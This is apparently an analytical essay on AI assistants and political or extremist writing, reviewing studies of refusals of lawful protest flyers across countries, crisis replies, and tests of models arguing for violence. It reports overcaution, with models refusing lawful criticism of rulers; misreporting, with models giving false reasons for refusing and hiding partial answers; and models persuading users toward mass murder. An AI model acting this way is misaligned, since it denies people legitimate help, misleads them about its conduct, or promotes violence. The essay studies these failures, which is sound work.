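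If the villain hates a real minority, the assistant can quote a few revealing phrases from the manifesto and convey the rest through a character reading it, such as the detective or the villain's sister. A complete, polished case for murdering members of that minority would be just as effective outside the book, and the novel rarely needs one because few readers want nine pages of a killer's reasoning. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT drops some of the history when a conversation grows too long, so the assistant may no longer have the earlier chapters that support the novelist's account. She may have to paste in the previous chapter.

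The next request is from a researcher who wants 500 invented attack manifestos to train a classifier. Researchers do need more examples, because they have only a few hundred genuine ones. However, 500 convincing manifestos would be dangerous if they leaked, and the assistant cannot check who is asking. OpenAI's 2025 rules make no "good cause" exception for new material of this kind. A classifier trained on invented manifestos might also learn to recognise the model's style instead of an attacker's.

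The assistant can still label texts the researcher already has, help write the coding instructions and explain how the arguments in such manifestos work. It can also write 500 furious but lawful leaflets in the voices of tenants, strikers and parents, a kind of comparison text that existing studies mostly lack. If the project needs new violent examples, an ordinary chat is the wrong place to settle that, but the developer could separately arrange access for a team whose identity and security it has checked.

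A user pastes in his leaflet about the allocation of council flats and asks the assistant to improve it. Half of the leaflet accuses the council of ignoring the waiting list, and the other half calls members of a local minority vermin. The assistant should sharpen the complaint about the waiting list, leave out the insults and tell him it has left them out. He may have a good case against the council, which allocated the flats and is the only party that can change the allocation.

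If he insists on keeping the word "vermin" and asks only for corrected spelling, it would be better for the assistant to decline to correct the lines that contain it. He has said that the text is a leaflet, and correct spelling would make it look more respectable to the people who receive it. This holds even though OpenAI's allowance for editing a user's own text seems to permit the correction, and any word processor would make it. A moderator who asked for a translation of the same leaflet should get an accurate one, including the insults. If the whole leaflet consisted of insults, there would be nothing left to improve, and the assistant could refuse but offer to help write to the council.

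### A name and a date

In the last request, a user asks the AI to make a page shorter and more powerful. The page names a surgeon whom the user blames for his wife's death, and it ends, "On 14 March he will answer for what he did."

The page doesn't endorse violence, and the closing sentence could refer to a disciplinary hearing, a protest outside the hospital or a killing. If the user has already pasted in a letter giving the date of the hearing, the assistant should help fully, since grief and fury are natural in such a statement. If he has asked which car park the surgeon uses and how late the staff entrance stays open, the assistant should not edit any of it, and the system should send the conversation for urgent human review.

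The reply in that second case should focus more on the user and the surgeon's safety than on the text. The assistant can say plainly that it is worried someone may get hurt, ask whether anyone is in danger now, and urge him to contact emergency services or someone he trusts. It shouldn't argue with him about whether the surgeon was negligent, because he may be right. If the danger passes, somebody could help him make a formal complaint.

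In a simpler example from OpenAI, a user writes only "I want to shoot someone." The preferred reply suggests talking to a trusted person or a professional if the user feels angry or overwhelmed. OpenAI considers a bare "I can't help with that" a minor fault, presumably because the user hasn't asked for anything the model could refuse. The preferred reply is still rather weak, because it doesn't ask whether the user has a particular person in mind or is near a gun, both of which a crisis worker would want to know.

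### Whether to ask about purpose

Without the letter or the questions about the car park, the assistant could ask what happens on 14 March. An honest answer would spare a grieving man an insulting refusal. If the assistant guessed instead, it would either treat him as a murderer or ignore the most worrying sentence on the page.

OpenAI's 2025 rules, however, forbade a model to ask users about their intent to decide whether to refuse. The rule on illicit behaviour gives no reason for this ban, but an example about political persuasion suggests one. A father of two describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments without tailoring them to him. Otherwise, anyone could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate, just as a user asked about their intent could easily pretend to be a novelist.

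False answers are likely to work. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave nine models the same innocent-looking questions with a harmless motive, a malicious one or none. The models often answered in full when the motive was harmless, and refused in various ways when it was malicious. A would-be attacker can easily invent a harmless motive. A tenant who admits he wants his landlord to be "scared" may therefore get less help than an attacker who claims to be writing a play.

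Routine questioning would also waste everyone's time. In the earlier example of the river manifesto, the assistant would have to question 999 harmless people to reach one attacker, who would probably lie. Many of the harmless people would notice that the assistant suspected them. People who write against a government that watches them would have good reason to stop using the assistant.

An AI model can ask what the text is for without asking the user to prove that he means no harm. Any editor needs to know who will read a leaflet and what the author hopes they will do next. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Spec encourages the model to seek clarification when a request is ambiguous. A developer could allow questions that would improve the draft and forbid ones meant only to vet the user.

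The date in the surgeon's case passes that test, because readers of the page will also want to know what happens on 14 March. If the user says it is the hearing, the assistant can write "At the disciplinary hearing on 14 March" into the final sentence. It doesn't have to decide whether to believe him, because the change makes the sentence clearer if he told the truth, and if he lied, the page announces a hearing, which is much less useful to an attacker. If he insists on removing the hearing, that is a reason for concern, though some people simply prefer a dramatic ending.

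Asking the user a question works because the answer changes the text. The assistant should not rely on an answer alone to write something that would be harmful if the answer were false, such as 500 attack manifestos for a user who claims to be a researcher. But an answer can be a reason to stop, for example if the user says he will leave the text at the scene of an attack.

### How users react to refusals

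Studies of refusals can help a developer decide how to refuse but are a poor guide to when to refuse. In their main study, Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people in the United States to act out harmless and malicious motives and rate the replies of several chatbots, which produced 3,840 ratings. People preferred full answers whichever motive they were acting out, so a developer that aimed only to satisfy its users would help the malicious ones too.

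The study compared full answers with four other kinds of reply. Flat refusals got the worst ratings. Refusals that gave a reason or offered related information did somewhat better. The best alternative to a full answer was what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, a general answer without details anyone could act on. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

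The study supports helping with most of a leaflet and leaving out one passage less strongly than it seems to, because its partial answers were deliberately vague and never admitted to holding anything back. An assistant that did the same when drafting would return a weak leaflet and let the campaigner believe it was the assistant's best work. OpenAI's rules generally forbid a model from quietly applying a restriction in a way that misleads the user, and a campaigner who later discovered the deception would be right to distrust the assistant's other edits.

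Zheng and colleagues did not test open partial help, in which the assistant writes nearly everything and names the part it left out. The closest reply they tested was a refusal that offered related information. People liked that reply less than the vague answers, perhaps partly because it admitted to refusing. But it also moved to another topic, whereas an edited leaflet is still the leaflet the user asked for, so I expect open partial help to do better than the refusals in the study.

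Training may explain why models seldom offer partial help. Zheng and colleagues also examined reward models, which score possible answers during training so that the assistant learns to give high-scoring ones. These often ranked partial compliance last, and several scored flat refusals highest when the motive was malicious. A developer that wants its assistant to leave out one paragraph and keep the other nine will probably have to reward that reply explicitly.

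Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* that explanations made people more satisfied with an AI system's occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. They had 599 people evaluate a series of 18 replies from a system that refused never, occasionally or often. The system refused because information was missing or conflicting, and the researchers avoided political questions, so people could react differently to a refused protest flyer. Still, it is plausible that polite explanations can't make up for refusing every third leaflet.

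The reason an assistant gives for refusing may matter too. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. Of the replies that didn't comply, 70 per cent gave an ethical reason, such as that the request was harmful or illegal, 23 per cent gave no reason, and 6 per cent referred to the model's own rules. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of refusals, but those released in early 2026 did so in 0 to 4 per cent.

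Li and colleagues worry that this style shames or provokes people, but they analysed only the models' words, not users' reactions. Nahar and colleagues cite research by Pasch that found a substantial penalty for ethics-based refusals. Pasch compared those refusals with ordinary answers, so the finding doesn't show that people would have preferred a refusal that blamed company policy.

A moral reason is at least accurate when a request really is for propaganda, but it is a bad choice for the climate group, most of whose text is fine. If the assistant writes "I can't support harmful activities," the group can't tell whether the objection is to the sabotage, the blockade or the whole campaign. If it writes "I've left out the paragraph about the bulldozers because it's a call to damage them," the group can check that reason against its own draft.

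The assistant should also supply an alternative instead of just offering one. Of the refusals Li and colleagues studied, 55 per cent offered help with something else, but only 39 per cent provided any. The man with the leaflet about council flats would get more from a finished paragraph about the waiting list than from an invitation to ask for one.

Misplaced concern for the user can be insulting. Some models in the same study responded to violent requests by suggesting professional help for the user's supposed urges, and Li and colleagues think this may feel like a diagnosis. A tenant who has called his landlord a parasite doesn't need a helpline number. The assistant should suggest such help only to users who have given some sign that they or others are in danger.

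### Replying to someone in crisis

Signs of suicide risk can be indirect. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has lost his job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The model should respond to the risk even though he hasn't mentioned suicide. A request to schedule a political statement and write a farewell to a sister calls for the same approach. The assistant can leave the statement aside, ask directly about suicide and give a crisis number for the user's country.

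Tone matters more here than in any other refusal. Li and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm described the act or the request as wrong. Many people considering suicide or self-harm already feel ashamed, and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. An assistant can refuse to polish a final statement without calling it selfish or disturbing.

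Some users will reject the helpline and ask for the text again. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested this with a scripted user who declined in the same words every time, and concluded that it is still unclear how a chatbot should respond. Repeating the helpline number in every message may make the user stop reading, while dropping the subject may suggest that the chatbot agrees nothing can be done.

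OpenAI's guidance could conflict here. Under its 2025 rules on mental health, the model must never change the subject or quit the conversation, but the company announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats with users who keep fixating on violence. Both policies would apply to a man who wants to kill a surgeon and then himself. Ending the chat would stop the assistant from giving him further help with the attack, but so would refusing to discuss the surgeon's movements while continuing to talk about the user's safety. Continuing the conversation in this way is better, at least until a person can take over.

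## When assistants refuse lawful political writing

In March 2026, researchers asked ten widely used models for flyers and satirical verses criticising presidents and kings. Several models refused often, and for most of them, refusal depended heavily on which country's leader was being criticised. A flyer of this kind should be an easy request because it calls for no violence, dehumanises nobody, and is among the kinds of speech that democracies protect most strongly.

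### Ten models and ten countries

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta funds the Board but had no part in the work. The Board chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each, it picked four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole.

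The Board made seven requests about each target. It asked for two pieces of critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. It asked for three yes-or-no opinions, on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it. It also asked for an argument that violence against the target was justified and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. With five repetitions of everything, the Board made 14,000 attempts, of which 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 usable responses.

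To label the refusals, people first read a random sample of 1,090 responses and refined the definition of a refusal as they debated the difficult cases. The final definition included explicit refusals such as "I can't help with that", but also a flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral, and a limerick that criticised no one. The Oversight Board then used the labelled examples to tune seven automatic classifiers, one for each request, using Zentropi's CoPE, a filter that applies a written policy. On 390 new responses, the classifiers matched human reviewers' labels 97 per cent of the time. They wrongly marked five responses as refusals and missed five actual refusals, so labelling errors can't explain the large differences that follow.

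The models refused 14 per cent of requests for critical flyers and limericks about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 per cent about countries with restrictive ones. They refused the two violent requests at similar rates, 94 per cent for permissive countries and 92 per cent for restrictive ones. They refused 41 per cent of requests for opinions about both sets of countries. The models as a group can therefore distinguish a protest flyer from a call to violence, and a country's speech laws were associated only with how often they refused the lawful criticism.

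The averages conceal very different models. The Oversight Board gives these refusal rates for critical flyers and limericks:

| Model | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

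GPT-5.2 was even-handed, but only because it refused nearly a quarter of requests regardless of the country. Claude Opus 4.1 was far more restrictive, refusing 82.5 per cent of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5 per cent of those about the other four permissive countries. It accounted for roughly two in five of the refusals in that column of the study.

Most of the models refused flyers more often than limericks. Rudeness can't be the reason, because a satirical limerick about a head of state is usually ruder than a flyer.

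Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast were also the most willing to write about violence, though each still refused nearly three-quarters of those requests. Gemini 3 Flash justified violence 46 per cent of the time, drawing on ideas such as the right to revolution and just war theory. The requests were for arguments against a particular living ruler or institution. An assistant has good reason to treat them differently from a request for an essay on whether tyrannicide can ever be right, which a student of political thought might need.

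### The reasons the models gave

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. It refused all five against each of Xi Jinping, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia and King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. It also refused four of the five against each of Lai Ching-te, the elected president of Taiwan, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the president of Turkey. In one of the Erdoğan refusals, it claimed not to write such flyers about "any political figure, regardless of country", which was untrue because it wrote the flyers against Trump.

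Gemini 3 Pro made a similar claim when it refused three of the five flyers against Xi, although it wrote every flyer against Trump, Charles and Erdoğan. When asked for flyers against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, it usually cited lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to royalty. GPT-5 mini objected to "persuasive political messaging" whatever the country. One reason Claude Opus 4.1 gave for declining a flyer against the Chinese government was that people might use it "in ways I cannot predict or control", a concern that applies to any flyer.

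The Oversight Board warns that these statements don't reliably explain the models' behaviour. A model generates its reason for refusing in much the same way as it generates any other text, and the reason can be fluent and wrong. If Gemini 3 Pro tells a user that it never writes protest flyers, the user has no reason to ask again. But if it refuses the Xi flyer three times in five, a user who asks three times has about a 78 per cent chance of getting one (1 − 0.6³).

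### What the study can't show

The Board sent its requests only in English and directly to the models, not through the consumer apps most people use. It switched off the cloud companies' extra filters and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, so an ordinary user might meet more refusals than the Board did. Two requests are also a small sample of political writing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer models since March, so the percentages are a poor guide for choosing an assistant today.

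The main conclusion, that the models extend repressive laws to people in free countries, has a more serious problem. The Oversight Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest about China or Saudi Arabia, and it sent its requests from an Australian internet address. But a model reached in this way normally doesn't receive the address, and the flyer request said at the start that the protest was in the country concerned. If a request is for a flyer for a protest in Thailand, it is reasonable to infer that people in Thailand will hand it out. The limerick request is better evidence because it didn't mention a protest, but a proper test of the Brisbane example would have to mention Brisbane.

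The two groups of countries differ in more than their laws. English-language text contains much less about King Sihamoni of Cambodia than about Trump, and *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some apparent refusals came from models that lacked information about the politician. Two of the Board's results fit the legal pattern poorly. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdoğan, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president. Taiwan has no such law in force but had the fifth-highest refusal rate.

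### Arguments and Facebook posts

The think tank The Future of Free Speech tested six chatbots for its report *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024). According to an extract on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, most of the chatbots refused more than 40 per cent of the prompts, and they were generally willing to argue one side of a question but not the other.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) repeated the exercise with eight newer models and 64 prompts on subjects such as reparations for slavery, the ban on Marine Le Pen's presidential candidacy and whether Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. In 24 of the prompts they asked for the arguments people make for a position, and in the other 40 they asked for a Facebook post promoting one. Six of the models supplied the arguments every time. The other two, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, refused some of the requests for arguments,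 all on subjects that are sensitive in China.

The Facebook posts were harder to get. Grok 4 wrote all of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 85 per cent, GPT-5 68 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 58 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen3 only 40 per cent. This was still a large improvement on the 2024 exercise, which used fewer prompts. In that exercise, Anthropic's model wrote none of the posts and Google's wrote a third.

A Facebook post can contain the same claims as a list of arguments, but in the user's own voice instead of attributed to "supporters". A campaigner needs the post, and refusing to write it achieves very little, because anyone with the list can write the post in ten minutes.

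*That Violates My Policies*, The Future of Free Speech's summary of the project, describes outright refusal as rare. That is hard to reconcile with Claude's 58 per cent, and fits better with a companion chapter in Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues' report. For that chapter, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University turned 50 news headlines into 264 questions and asked four models to answer each one, first directly and then as a social media post. None of the models refused anything. But when the post was supposed to answer "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek argued for "yes" 22 per cent of the time. For example, when asked for a post against public funding for broadcasters, DeepSeek wrote one calling public broadcasting a lifeline.

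Some of these reversals may be mistakes. The models had to find arguments for an answer and then write a post that didn't repeat the question, which makes it easy to misinterpret "no". The program that judged the posts also agreed with human readers only 89 per cent of the time. But both models kept to the requested side in more than 90 per cent of their direct answers, so confusion probably doesn't explain all the reversals. The two parts of the report also used different material. Calvet-Bademunt and his co-authors' prompts were deliberately contentious, while many of the headline questions were mild, including one about festivals for Caribbean American Heritage Month.

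### SpeechMap's running count

Most of these studies tested models at a single point in time, but SpeechMap, a volunteer project, keeps asking new models to write contentious political and social texts and publishes all the results. In a 2026 update, it had about 569,000 responses from 269 models. The models complied in 63.6 per cent of cases, refused in 28.3 per cent and were evasive in 7.4 per cent. Those figures include many old and small models, and the recent ones vary widely. Grok 4.20 completed 98.2 per cent of requests when it reasoned before answering, while Claude Opus 4.5 completed 50.7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended reasoning, 29 per cent.

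An assistant could score well below 100 per cent and still make no mistakes by its own rules. AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* describes nearly 500 themes, ranging from satire and civil protest to a request to argue for outlawing Judaism. A developer with a rule against promoting religious discrimination could defend refusing that last request, but not refusing to help with an ordinary protest. It is hard to believe, though, that an assistant that completes fewer than a third of the requests is refusing only what its rules forbid.

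The scores also depend on which AI model judges the responses. When SpeechMap compared possible judges on a deliberately mixed set of responses, most agreed with the existing judge a little less than 80 per cent of the time. Changing the judge altered about 5 per cent of all verdicts. The overall totals hardly moved, but Anthropic's average fell from 42.9 to 39.3. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, but the gap between Claude and Grok is much too large to be explained by the choice of judge.

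### Organising in China

Changing one detail at a time is a better way to find out what triggers a refusal. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests on 18 topics and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Half the requests were for help expressing an opinion and half for help organising other people. Half supported the government and half opposed it. All concerned lawful, non-violent activity.

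The four American models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused 22.9 per cent of the requests about China and none about the foreign democracy. They refused 15 per cent of the requests to organise and 0.5 per cent of the requests to express an opinion. Together, these figures imply that nearly every refusal was of a request to organise something in China, and that the models refused about 45 per cent of those requests. They would help somebody criticise the Chinese government or organise a petition in Atlanta. Asking for help to organise raised the refusal rate by about 22 percentage points if the activity opposed the government and by about 7 if it supported the government.

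Liu and colleagues found a much stronger version of this in four Chinese models, which refused 86 per cent of the requests about China and 24 per cent of those about the foreign democracy. One of them, Kimi, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but recommended official channels for Chinese cities. The Chinese models refused more than half of the requests to organise support for a government, and 42 per cent of requests that only criticised one. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four did so and classified 95 per cent of the mere criticism correctly, so the refusals didn't come from confusing criticism with organising.

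The language of the request affected how the Chinese models avoided helping. In English they mostly refused openly. In Chinese, 23 per cent of their political answers neither refused nor gave the help requested, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting only refusals would therefore overstate how helpful they were in Chinese.

### Why the models refuse

One possible cause is the text the models learn from, some of which governments have censored or written. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study published in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. When asked in English, it replied that China generally isn't considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said this depended on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

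But training text can't be the main cause of the differences between models. Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for critical material, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 per cent of those about restrictive countries, although Google probably trained them on much the same text. Grok 4.20 is an even clearer case, because its SpeechMap score fell from 98.2 to 62.6 per cent when it answered without reasoning first. A model may well learn from its training text that criticising the Thai king is dangerous, but whether it refuses seems to depend mostly on later training and the instructions it receives.

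Caution about public action has the best support of the proposed explanations. Three groups of researchers, using quite different requests, found that models refuse to write flyers more often than limericks, Facebook posts more often than arguments, and organising material more often than opinion. But caution can't be the whole explanation, because the American models didn't refuse the petition in Atlanta.

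A general rule against attacking named leaders explains much less. The models that cited such a rule constantly broke it. Liu and colleagues also found their gap between China and other places by changing only the cities and the word for the government, so a rule about named leaders would not explain that gap.

The remaining explanation is deference to local law, or at least worry about it. When the models in the Oversight Board's study advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57 per cent of their rationales mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent for permissive countries. Developers train models not to help with crimes and not to put users in danger. That training could easily carry over to a peaceful march where police arrest marchers. This would explain why organising in China is the worst combination for American models, without any government having asked for it. Suzor,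 a Board member who helped lead the study, also thinks inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship, as he writes in *An Export We Don't Want*.

The explanation is a guess, since nobody outside the companies can see how they trained the models, and it doesn't fit the case of Taiwan. A flyer against Lai Ching-te is legal in Taipei and endangers nobody. Perhaps the models have learned to treat anything connected with China's territorial claims as sensitive. A simpler explanation for the Chinese models is that Chinese regulations require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability, but Liu and colleagues don't claim that their experiment proves this.

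### What the developers have said and done

Tang reports that the Associated Press emailed several AI companies about the Oversight Board's study and received no immediate replies. The companies' earlier statements, which Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected, suggest that they accept part of the criticism. Google said it had worked to reduce refusals of harmless requests, and OpenAI had introduced a form of training meant to replace many outright refusals with safe partial answers. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 more often responded to ambiguous requests with general information instead of refusing.

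Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 per cent of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7 per cent for an earlier model. The Oversight Board found that Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about the permissive countries and 30 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. Both results could be accurate if Meta tested mainly subjects that Americans debate. To learn how its assistant treats a Cambodian dissident, a company has to include requests about Cambodia in its tests.

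Anthropic has also said that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. This is a good reason for Claude to avoid telling people whom to support, and it probably explains many of its refusals to give an opinion. But it is not a reason to refuse to write a flyer, because a flyer expresses the user's opinion. Being even-handed about flyers means writing them equally well for users who disagree.

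xAI reacted most directly to a measurement. After Grok 4 Fast scored about 78 per cent, well below the company's usual results, xAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation and asked SpeechMap for a new test. The score rose to 94.1 per cent with reasoning and 97.9 per cent without it. At least some over-refusal is therefore cheap to remove. A developer that did this without also checking violent requests, though, could make its assistant more useful to propagandists and never notice.

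The Oversight Board wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, and to tell users when a law or government pressure has influenced an answer, naming the country and the restriction. The second request is hard to meet. If a model picked up its caution by accident in training, there may be no restriction to name, and the model would probably invent one. The company would first have to test the model across countries to find out where its behaviour changes.

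### When the user could be prosecuted

Thai law allows up to 15 years in prison for insulting the king. If a student in Bangkok asks for a flyer against him and the assistant writes one without mentioning the law, it has served her badly. She may be new to politics or have assumed that a cartoon wouldn't count. The same goes for someone organising a petition in Shanghai. Some caution is justified in these cases, and a developer shouldn't try to remove all of it to get a higher score.

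But refusing is a poor way to be cautious. Many dissidents already know far more about the risks than they could learn from a model, and have decided to take them. A refusal doesn't help them, and a beginner learns nothing about the risks from a vague one about "sensitive" content. The assistant would do better to state the law and the possible sentence in a line or two. It could suggest criticising the lèse-majesté law instead of the king, and leaving out the volunteers' names, since they would share the danger. If she still wants the original flyer, the assistant should write it. The risk is hers to take, and international human rights law doesn't allow people to be punished for criticising their rulers.

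An assistant may still have reason to follow some local restrictions on political speech. In Britain, where ministers answer to voters and independent courts are still reviewing the ban on Palestine Action, a developer has a better case for having the assistant stop at the warning and offer lawful wording for the placard.

If a company operates in Thailand, the authorities could also prosecute its staff or block its service. Social media companies have dealt with similar demands by blocking a post only in the country that objects to it. An AI company could likewise refuse to write a flyer only in the country that prohibits it, provided it tells users there that the law is the reason and keeps the restriction out of the model that everyone else uses. A Thai student in Brisbane should then get her flyer, though she might still want a warning about the legal risk if she plans to fly home.

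## When assistants help write extremist propaganda, and what harm follows

Some models that refuse to write a flyer against a king will argue for murder when instructed to. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, has measured how often models attempt such arguments with its Attempt to Persuade Eval. The harm such writing does is much harder to establish, because most persuasion experiments concern ordinary politics and the evidence about attackers comes from a handful of cases.

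### Arguing for violence on instruction

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) used 600 statements that a program generated and people checked. The statements included harmless opinions, political controversies and conspiracy theories, and 100 of them urged acts that almost nobody would defend, such as mass murder, torture and human trafficking.

The researchers told the model under test to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o played the user, who initially rejected the statement. GPT-4o also judged whether the tested model tried to persuade the user in each message. The researchers didn't measure whether the arguments worked, because an argument that fails with one reader may succeed with another.

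Every model argued for the harmless statements. GPT-4o also tried to persuade the user on 59 of the hundred harmful ones, but it refused every time the researchers asked it to help commit the same acts. Its training against helping with crimes apparently didn't stop it from trying to talk someone else into them. This matters for attack manifestos because they often contain a lot of argument and few instructions. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had rejected ISIS that peaceful methods might be too weak to end injustice. Most of the attackers Kupper and Meloy studied made the same last-resort argument.

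In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models in February 2026. The table shows how often various models tried to persuade on the hundred harmful statements.

| Model | Attempts to persuade |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4 | About 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 to 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
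| Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning briefly | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning at length | About 25% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a company can bring the rate close to zero. The rate for Google's Gemini Pro models rose and fell between releases, so a low rate in one version doesn't reliably predict a low rate in the next. All three companies have released newer models since the test.

The instructions described the task as research and pressed the model to try very hard. Without those sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade 75 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also judged the conversations imperfectly, agreeing with human reviewers 77 per cent of the time on a sample of messages about harmful acts that excluded outright refusals. But four other models, judging the same conversations, found that GPT-4o itself tried to persuade between 56 and 65 per cent of the time, so the large differences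 in the table are probably real.

A yes-or-no measure doesn't distinguish a weak argument from a skilful one. *XGUARD* (2025), a benchmark of 3,840 prompts about extremist content, instead grades each answer on five levels of severity. Kowal and colleagues also tried a finer scale, but their judging model couldn't reliably tell one degree of persuasion from the next.

In the Oversight Board's study, Gemini 3 Pro often refused to criticise the authorities in restrictive countries. The two groups of researchers worded their requests differently, but it seems that the same model can be too cautious about protest and still argue for violence far too readily. Making the model more cautious in general would reduce the second fault but worsen the first.

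### Tests of hateful and terrorist writing

Other organisations have tested more models, but mostly for something other than whether they would write propaganda. In 2025, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League held more than 25,000 chats with six models, using prompts based on what average users might ask. They scored how well the models recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist ideas (*Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism*, 2026). Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100. Some models wrote YouTube scripts claiming that Jewish-controlled banks caused economic collapses.

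The models did worst at summarising documents, sometimes giving the arguments for a hateful theory without any warning or rebuttal. A reader who trusts the summary could be misled. But a content moderator may want an accurate summary without commentary, and OpenAI's rules allow one, so a low score doesn't always mean the model made a mistake.

For ADL's *The Safety Divide*, researchers sent each of ten prompts ten times to each of 17 models that anyone can download. The prompt asking for Holocaust denial produced harmful content in 14 per cent of answers, or about 24 out of 170. Some of the prompts imitated a user trying to get round safeguards, so this figure does not cleanly measure how the models respond to plain requests. ADL looked for harmful content partly by searching for words such as "kill" and "racist", although people reviewed the results. The search could miss a polished denial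 of the Holocaust that used none of these words, and could flag a refusal that called the request racist.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) covers 27 models and almost 2,500 single questions drawn from real terrorist uses of AI. The models refused fully in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent, they refused at first but then supplied the content, much like the answer OpenAI marks as wrong in its ISIS pamphlet example. About a third of all answers gave an attacker more help than an easy web search would. The published summary gives no separate figure for propaganda, and its most detailed results concern weapons.

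The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Killer Apps* found that Perplexity assisted would-be attackers in every response and Meta AI in 97 per cent, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Gizmodo reports that the researchers sent two messages suggesting that the user was considering violence, then two asking for help with it. The help concerned matters such as targets and weapons, so these figures don't show whether the chatbots would write a manifesto. None of these tests gives a current refusal rate for the plainest request, a leaflet celebrating an attack.

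### What AI-written arguments do to readers

Researchers began to worry about machine-written propaganda well before ChatGPT. In 2020 Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that is now very old, could imitate extremist writing after seeing a few examples. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested persuasion directly by showing 8,221 Americans either real foreign propaganda articles, GPT-3's versions of them or nothing. About 24 per cent of people who read nothing agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the original and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version.

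*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people's agreement by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the model moved it by about 10. A little over a third of the effect remained a month later. The most persuasive set-up moved agreement by about 16 points, but it also made more false claims.

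These are large effects by the standards of political campaigning, but they are weak evidence about recruitment to violence, because someone can move from 45 to 55 on a question about rail ownership without taking on any risk or overcoming any moral objection. Many participants had probably thought little about the issue beforehand, whereas nearly everyone already has a firm view on murdering worshippers. The researchers also paid participants for their attention, which a propagandist usually can't do.

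A rare effect can also be hidden in an average. As an invented example, suppose a manifesto turned one reader in 100,000 violent. If all 76,977 participants had read it, the expected number of attackers would be less than one, and the experiment would almost certainly have missed the effect. Among a million online readers, the expected number would be ten. Experiments on opinion therefore can't rule out this serious danger, and no ethics committee would approve a study large enough to look for it.

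Research on extremist material gives only slightly more guidance. Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies of media and radicalisation and found modest correlations, a little above 0.2, between exposure to radical content online and radical attitudes or behaviour. People who already hold radical views also seek out the content, which could explain much of the connection. In the experiments the team reviewed, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

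### Whether better prose matters

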